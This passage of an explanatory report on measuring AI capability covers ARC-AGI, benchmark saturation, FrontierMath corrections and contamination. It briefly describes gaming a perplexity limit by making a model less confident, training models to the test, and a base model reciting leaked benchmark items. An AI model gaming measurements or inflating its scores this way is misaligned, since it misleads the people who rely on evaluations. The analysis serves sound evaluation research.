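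Ten models took text and image versions of the tests. Their overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, which supports running only a few tests. But their scores on the image version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). For the six models that also had scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87.

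With only ten models, the 0.09 correlation is very imprecise. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. The result is a good reason to test more models on visual reasoning, but it does not prove that visual reasoning is independent of the general factor.

Nine people averaged about 44% on the text version of Raven's matrices, while earlier research had found an average of 81% on the image version. The models generally found images harder than text. The text and image puzzles were not identical, but a single scale of difficulty would still fit both groups poorly. In the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information about the boxes. Even so, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the only models whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses across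 the tests resembled people's about as closely as people's resembled one another's. The other eight showed almost no resemblance or did relatively better where people struggled, so a person's results would be a poor guide to where those models would have trouble.

A few tests are therefore enough to rank models roughly on abilities similar to those already tested, but not to support a claim of general competence, which also depends on abilities that every model lacks or that nobody has measured.

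### Perplexity as a single yardstick

Some AI developers have considered using a single measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea that came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

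A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers can measure perplexity on text about any subject, without exam questions or human graders.

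Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity can also hide differences that a set of benchmarks would reveal. On a text that is half ordinary prose and half mathematics, a model that gives the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 in the prose and 1/8 in the mathematics has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that gives them 1/4 throughout.

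Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. For example, a company could make a model less confident without changing which token it ranks as most likely. This would worsen the model's perplexity and so keep it within the limit.

His other objection was that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training rewards success instead of predicting text accurately, so it can make a model much better at a task without improving its perplexity. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable this way, and their perplexity might barely change.

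## Could a test of learning new tasks replace the list?

Benchmark averages, ability profiles and perplexity all measure what a system can already do. A developer with enough training data can raise performance on almost any fixed set of tasks, so some researchers would rather measure how efficiently a system learns new ones. A system that could learn anything a person can, as quickly as a person can, would not need to start with every ability on a list, because it could acquire whatever it lacked.

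### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed so far.
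- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a chess opponent, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.

Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to find out by acting. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in a wide range of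 environments but rejects this justification.

The formula doesn't require a list of abilities. Memory raises the total when an environment gives an early clue that matters later, and understanding other minds raises it when an environment contains other agents.

Nobody can calculate the total. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those never finish running, and no general method can identify them all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) replaces the infinite sum with the agent's average reward over a random sample of programs in a very simple programming language.

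The scores still depend on the choice of language, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. An operation built into one machine may take many instructions on another. Suppose there are only two environments, a sorting game and a maze. Agent A earns 0.9 in the sorting game and 0.1 in the maze, and Agent B does the reverse. On a machine where the sorting game takes 2 bits and the maze takes 6, A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.04. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.23.

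Adding more environments does not solve this problem. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, however unintelligent, there is a reference machine under which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. Choosing the machine is therefore much like choosing the rows of a coverage grid, but it is much harder for a reader to see what the choice favours.

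### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the human range of tasks an explicit part of his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. In a simplified form,

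intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at the same new game. Both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 100 units of practice and the second needs 900. Adding knowledge and practice gives denominators of 200 and 1,000, so the first learner is five times as intelligent by this measure. More training can make the second learner a better player, but it also increases the denominator.

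Chollet's full definition, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on program lengths that cannot be computed. It also requires an estimate of prior knowledge, which is infeasible for a language model trained on much of the internet. A practical test has to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant instead.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Patients, for example, would choose a good surgeon who learned slowly over a mediocre one who learned quickly.

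### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published his definition with a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The tasks require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. Each task has its own rule and only a few examples, so memorised answers and statistical patterns from a large training set should not help much.

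The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. Its paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes results on the first two. People take about 30 seconds per task on version 1. In the first competition, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly raised scores. Scores rose in 2024, when competitors began to train their models further during the test and OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

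Version 2 came out in March 2025 and kept the format, but its tasks combine several rules or require the test-taker to work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take about five minutes on each task. The foundation wanted to test whether the new reasoning models could handle longer chains of reasoning.

Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that have no instructions and no stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to work out from what happens after each move. The foundation designed the games to expose three weaknesses that static puzzles cannot: poor exploration, an inability to work out the goal, and an inability to revise a plan.

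| Version | People | AI at or soon after launch | Best AI result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 64% of tasks on average | About 20% | 98.5% |
| 2 (2025) | About half the tasks | About 3% | 95.8% |
| 3 (2026) | Finished the game in 42% of attempts | 0.5% | 100% |

The latest AI scores come from ARC Prize's results table. The human figures are less directly comparable with those scores. The 64% comes from *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study in which more than 1,700 people recruited online attempted the public tasks. For version 2, nine or ten people tried each task in the scoring set, and about five of them solved it.

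The foundation describes version 3 as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people from a panel of about ten finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games, which are used for the official scores, are harder than the public ones.

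### Counting moves

Version 3 is the closest the series has come to measuring efficiency. If the median successful person finished a level in h moves and the AI system took a moves, the system's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A system that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 0.5% at launch could therefore mean that a model finished some early levels very slowly, not that it solved one game in 200.

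In a forum post, momom2 objects that this rule guarantees high human scores, penalizes anything below them and makes superhuman performance impossible to measure. The first two complaints are partly right. The human figure for each level excludes everyone who failed that level, and a person who finished every level with 50% more moves than the median would score only 44%. The third is true of the headline score, but superhuman performance can still be seen in the move counts used to calculate it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat the human figure on 96% of levels in September 2026 and used about 52% fewer moves per level on average.

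The bigger weakness is that the scoring rule counts only moves within the game as experience. Chollet's definition also puts prior knowledge and earlier practice in the denominator, but the rule omits both. If a developer let a model practise on a million similar games, the model would probably need fewer moves on the next one and score higher, even though it might be no more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

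The score also doesn't include computation, although the foundation reports cost separately. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

### Does novelty last?

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. On version 2, the winning team in the first competition scored 24%, but The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks by December 2025, nine months after launch. Version 3 remained difficult for less than six months. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a May 2026 review of 160 attempts by the two models, found that one common failure was understanding the immediate effect of a move but misunderstanding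 the game as a whole. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% at the start of September.

The foundation believes that leading models overfitted to the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. While solving a version 2 task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. This is the correct colour code for ARC tasks, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, so the model had almost certainly seen plenty of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent and solve new tasks in the same style, check the answers by computer, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, a private task with a new rule may be fairly familiar to the model.

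A result from the 2026 competition also suggests that a system can do well on ARC without being generally capable. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for version 2. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

The foundation tried to make version 3 harder to prepare for. It kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them differ from the 25 public ones. It also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together, the games were probably too similar. (This is a practical relative of Legg and Hutter's K, since it uses program length to measure how much two games have in common.)

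Researchers at Duke University designed a harness, the software that runs a model and manages what it sees, with a few public games in mind. In early tests, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

These precautions can keep the games new, but not the format. The foundation released three games as a preview in July 2025, so developers had more than a year to build imitations before Astra's result. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI did so. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can learn unseen games of this kind very quickly, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a kind of task nobody had anticipated.

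The three versions do at least show that a model's score in one format can be a poor predictor of its score in another. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on version 1 and are about two points apart on version 2. On version 3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling scores 2.6%. Differences in the test set-up may explain part of this gap.

### The set-up can matter as much as the model

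In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

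It now publishes scores from both kinds of set-up. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its reasoning between moves, and at best 62.7% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large rise in two months. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

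The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing models, and argues that a future AGI should be able to succeed with only the notes it chooses to keep. Either way, a low score on a test of learning may reflect poor access to memory.

### Games and learning in general

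Scores on the ARC-AGI series have reflected real changes in AI. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while developers scaled up ordinary language models, then jumped with the first reasoning models, which proved much more useful for programming. But some conclusions drawn from the series soon became outdated. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) contrasts scores above 90% on many MMLU subjects with scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and infers that broad knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems are independent challenges. The best models now do well on both tests, though knowledge and reasoning may still be separate abilities that developers improved separately.

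*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The move to games reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a clear signal when the player finishes a level, and most take people only a few minutes. A new hospital receptionist, by contrast, learns over weeks from written instructions, colleagues' advice and patients' reactions, and may never find out that she handled a call badly. The games don't test whether a player can learn from an explanation or still remember a lesson a month later.

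Perception and social skills would also need their own tests. The designers excluded language, numbers and recognisable pictures, and made the games turn-based so that quick perception would not matter. These are sensible ways to isolate reasoning, but they mean that a perfect score is no evidence that a system can follow a conversation in a noisy room. The closest the games come to testing social understanding is having players recognise that some objects on the grid pursue goals.

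A broader test of learning could ask a system to pick up an unfamiliar accent, a family's private jokes or the customs of a new workplace. But its designers would need a list to decide which kinds of learning to include. Burnell and colleagues treat learning as one faculty among ten, which seems more realistic than using a test of learning to replace the other nine.

The foundation itself doesn't claim that the series could replace every other test. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but not AGI, and says it made clear at launch that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It acknowledges that the games are closed-ended and much simpler than the real world. It aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and because it expects that gap to keep shifting, it intends to replace each version with a new one.

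Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test invention, the creation of new ideas. The earlier versions were informative largely because ordinary people could do tasks that leading AI systems could not. If most people also fail the new tasks, a low AI score will be much weaker evidence of a gap between AI and human learning.

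## What does a saturated benchmark still show?

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and its scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists three saturated benchmarks: ARC-AGI-3, the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored about 98% or higher on each. Such scores may mean that the systems have mastered the ability being tested, or only that the test has no questions hard enough to expose what they still lack.

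### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows, as when five models all score 98–99%. If the scores are close together but far from the ceiling, such as 40–41%, the benchmark has stagnated. A new kind of model may then spread the scores out again, as reasoning models did on ARC-AGI-1.

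A benchmark can still rank models that have passed human level. If people average 70% on a test and the five best models score between 75% and 95%, the test separates those models even though all of them beat the human average. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, where scores can keep rising after AI passes the human baseline. Many benchmarks also lack reliable human scores, which is one reason Akhtar and colleagues left human level out of their definition of saturation.

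### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the top scores are with an index from 0 to 1. They take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and estimate the standard error of each, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff)

Here n_eff is the effective number of items. The standard error of the gap between the two models combines both errors:

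SE(gap) = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

The normalised range R is the gap divided by its standard error, and the index shrinks as R grows:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. Akhtar and colleagues call the index high when it is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

The result depends heavily on n_eff. By default it is the square root of the real number of items, so a benchmark with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the best model scores 92% on those 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 90%:

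| | Default (about 32 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Index | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The same two scores can indicate very high or low saturation, depending on whether the standard error uses the full number of items or its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With a full count, the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever seem saturated. The square root is a practical compromise rather than an estimate of the real uncertainty, and it can be very conservative. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points. That is only 1.23 standard errors using the square root, below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, but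 about 8.7 using the full count.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the choice affects the results. When they switched to the full count, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

The comparison also uses only total scores, although both models answered the same questions. If the model with 92% answered correctly every question the other did, plus 20 more, luck would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap. If each model got dozens of questions right that the other missed, the two-point gap could easily be luck.

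A benchmark can have a high index even when scores are well below the ceiling, because the formula uses only the gap and the chance error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. LiveBench, whose designers regularly update its questions, has a higher index of 0.99, but its best scores were about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that LiveBench has stagnated.

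### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them public, using leaderboard scores. Saturation was high or very high on 29, including 14 where it was very high. These counts use the index's default setting, and counting every item in full could only lower them. They also include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench, so they don't mean that AI had mastered nearly half of what the field tests.

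Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. Under the default, a benchmark with 16 times as many items has half the standard error. The advice to use larger test sets is still sound, because they make it possible to detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was one example, but the best systems have since scored above 95% on all three versions, so expert design may only delay saturation.

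Two other popular safeguards showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and those with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, though, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from privacy. Keeping questions private is also meant to stop them from leaking into training data.

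The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is mixed. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. In a joint model of many properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. A joint model can detect a trend that isn't visible in the raw figures, for example if older benchmarks also happen to be larger, but this one had to estimate many effects from only 60 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, although their data can't separate that from models becoming more capable over time.

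### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath shows how quickly even a very hard benchmark can saturate. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, after GSM8K and MATH had become too easy to separate the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the original 300 problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The problems ranged from hard undergraduate questions to early doctoral research, and the leading models solved less than 2% of them.

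In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. To write them, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent several weeks on a piece of research, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

| Version | System | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Best at launch, July 2025 | About 5% |
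| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists two of the corrected version's 43 problems as public and the rest as private. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 private problems, so another model could beat it by only one problem, or about 2.4 points.

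量子位 also reports that AI had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and that Astra solved the last one. This is a weaker achievement than a 100% score, because it combines the successes of many models and attempts. Counting every problem a system has ever solved also gives it credit for answers it can't produce reliably. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each time, but eight different problems in total.

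By the saturation index, Tier 4 was not saturated when Astra came out. Vellum, a software company, reproduced OpenAI's comparison, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 each scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. If the top five are these three models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the index is about 0.18, because the gap between Astra and Opus 5 is large. If the fifth model solved 38 of the 41 problems, the index would rise to about 0.85. In September 2026, Tier 4 could still be used to compare Astra with its rivals, but it had almost no room left to measure progress beyond Astra.

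### Faulty questions and false ceilings

A benchmark's real ceiling can be well below 100%. If the stored answers to a tenth of the questions are wrong, a system that answers everything correctly will score about 90%. If several excellent systems level off there, readers may wrongly conclude that the remaining questions are too hard for AI. Faulty marking has the same effect. For example, some tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject programs that work.

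In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI had found more errors than expected during its own testing, according to 量子位, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of all problems.

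In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the original marking had made all 19 impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%. The true ceiling may have been higher, since some errors may not have changed the answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board, including by about ten points for Fable 5 on Tier 4, but left the rankings largely unchanged. The original scores therefore understated the models' ability but still gave roughly the right ranking. Part of the jump from 38% to 97.6% came from repairing the test.

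A false ceiling can also distort forecasts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined repeated runs of several models to find how many problems AI could solve at least once. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one of those was a problem that no other run had solved. Some of the unsolved problems were probably out of reach because their stored answers were wrong, so these diminishing returns, which looked like a limit of the models, were probably due in part to errors in the benchmark.

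### Mastery or a test that has run out?

A system that has mastered an ability should do well on new questions of the same kind and solve them by sound methods. If a system got a full score only because the test lacked hard enough questions, small changes to the task may reveal weaknesses.

FrontierMath checks only final answers, so a lucky numerical shortcut gets the same score as a proper argument. When Tier 4 launched, AI had solved three of its problems, partly by relying on correct but unjustified assumptions. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last problem to be solved. He said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. That similarity is good evidence of mastery, but for only one problem.

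First Proof (2026) provides a broader check. In October 2026 the project gave five AI systems ten research problems in fields from geometry to statistics. The systems had to write out their solutions, and 30 expert reviewers graded them without knowing which system wrote which. Astra on its own solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, and writing a proof is a different task from giving a final answer. Still, a model that had only learned to guess Tier 4 answers would be unlikely to solve seven. The reviewers also found weaknesses that Tier 4 doesn't measure. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and all the systems' exposition was generally weak.

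A model may also score high because its developer has seen the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. The difference was not statistically significant, but leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern.

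Astra's score on ExploitBench fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the launch by the consultancy noze. The 100% score was therefore poor evidence that Astra could exploit unfamiliar flaws equally well. The Tier 4 results are more reassuring, since most of the evidence favours real mastery of problems with known, easily checked answers.

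### The harder cells

A saturated benchmark fills in the easier cells of a row in the coverage grid but provides no evidence about the harder ones. Epoch AI has also tried to test one of those harder cells. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their significance and difficulty. With this benchmark included, part of the mathematics row looks like this:

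| Type of problem | Benchmark | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| School competition | MATH-500 | 99.2% |
| Research problem with a known, checkable answer | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| Research proof of at most 12 pages | First Proof, third batch | 9 of 10 |
| Significant open problem | FrontierMath Erdős | 2 of 68 |

Each system had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. A reader who saw only the first two rows of the table might have expected Astra to do far better.

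Astra may also be better at mathematics than its low score suggests. Every solution had to be in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding the idea behind it. Epoch AI mentions an AI proof about another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

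AI systems had also resolved other open problems by then, but those successes can't fill in the cell. As Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős*, companies announce the problems their systems solve but rarely disclose how many they tried. A fixed list sets the total number of problems, so readers can calculate a success rate.

Models can still make mistakes in the easier cells. According to Epoch AI's article on classic reasoning benchmarks, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one GSM8K question, though people also get it wrong. The other rows of the grid need their own evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

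### Replacing and retiring benchmarks

Designers usually respond to saturation by building a harder test, which then saturates too. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes this cycle to better models and the likely presence of many benchmarks in training data. The cycle is also getting faster. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says that a new benchmark is increasingly unlikely to last more than a year. Even METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete has saturated, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

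Adding more questions at the same difficulty is an inefficient way to keep a benchmark useful. Suppose two models have true success rates of 99.5% and 99%. The benchmark would need about 2,300 questions for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, assuming every question counts in full and the models' errors are independent. On harder questions, where the same models succeed 70% and 60% of the time, about 175 would be enough. But harder questions are difficult to write once AI can match the experts who write them.

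Reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text questions that are quick to answer, easy to grade and still answered better by human experts than by AI. Epoch AI's article on classic reasoning benchmarks proposes giving up at least one of these features. Its writer and his colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each one. The top models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Benchmarks can also use judges who already assess human work, as when the official graders of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions. Open mathematical problems don't require human experts to outperform AI, because a computer can sometimes check a solution that nobody knew beforehand.

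Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. The right time depends on what people use the benchmark for. MATH-500 is nearly useless for choosing between the five best models, whose scores differ by at most five questions. A developer could still use it to check whether a model small enough to run on a phone had lost the ability to do competition mathematics. Results on older tests also help place weaker models on a common scale, such as the one Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks.

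When several systems can solve the same problems, their costs become more informative. In First Proof's October test, Astra alone cost $36, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and solved two more problems. In the previous batch, the OpenAI model underlying Astra had cost more than three times as much as Astra did in October and solved two fewer problems.

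## How do leaked questions and training for the test distort scores?

Like the pupils who had learned the examiners' route, an AI model can pass a test without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure. There are four main ways this happens:

- The training data contains the exact test questions.
- The training data contains paraphrases of the questions, or their solutions.
- The developer trains the model on many tasks of the same type as the benchmark's.
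- The developer tests many variants of a model and reports only the best score.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Overfitting to a benchmark is any score gain that doesn't carry over to new items testing the same ability. Either can occur without the other, since a model may have seen a question it could have answered anyway, or may be overfitted to a benchmark whose questions it has never seen.

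### Leaked questions

Many leaks are probably accidental, because developers train on text from the web and people post benchmark questions there. How much a leak inflates a score depends on the share of items that leaked (L), the model's success rate on those items (r) and the success rate it would have had without the leak (a):

inflation = L × (r − a)

Suppose a fifth of a test's questions leaked and a model gets 95% of those right. A model that would otherwise have scored 60% gains 7 points, while one that would have scored 90% gains only 1. Leaks therefore help weak models most, and can make them look closer to strong ones than they are.

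Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to look for leaks in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) did this with four Chinese base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote the next questions in the test, with their answers. In one programming solution, it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

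The study counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA.

When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The drop is strong evidence of a leak, but the adjusted score is a poor estimate of ERNIE's ability because it assumes the model couldn't have solved any leaked item by itself. On GSM8K, the adjustment cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But the model had recited 80.1% of the problems, so it must have solved about 86% of the rest (17.2 out of 19.9). Either ERNIE is good at grade-school mathematics, or it had also seen the other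 problems without reciting them. Testing it on new problems would help to show which explanation is right.

### Paraphrases and solutions

Developers often search their training data for long strings of words that also appear in a test, and delete the matches. This filter misses paraphrased test questions. Paraphrases can also go undetected when researchers look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on original and reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026) showed this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, using results from 74 small models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

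Models trained on the original questions scored about 19 points higher on those than on paraphrased versions, after adjusting for the paraphrases' difficulty. Models trained on the paraphrases showed no such advantage, so this comparison would not have detected their contamination. A comparison with newly generated questions did detect it, showing a gap of about 33 points.

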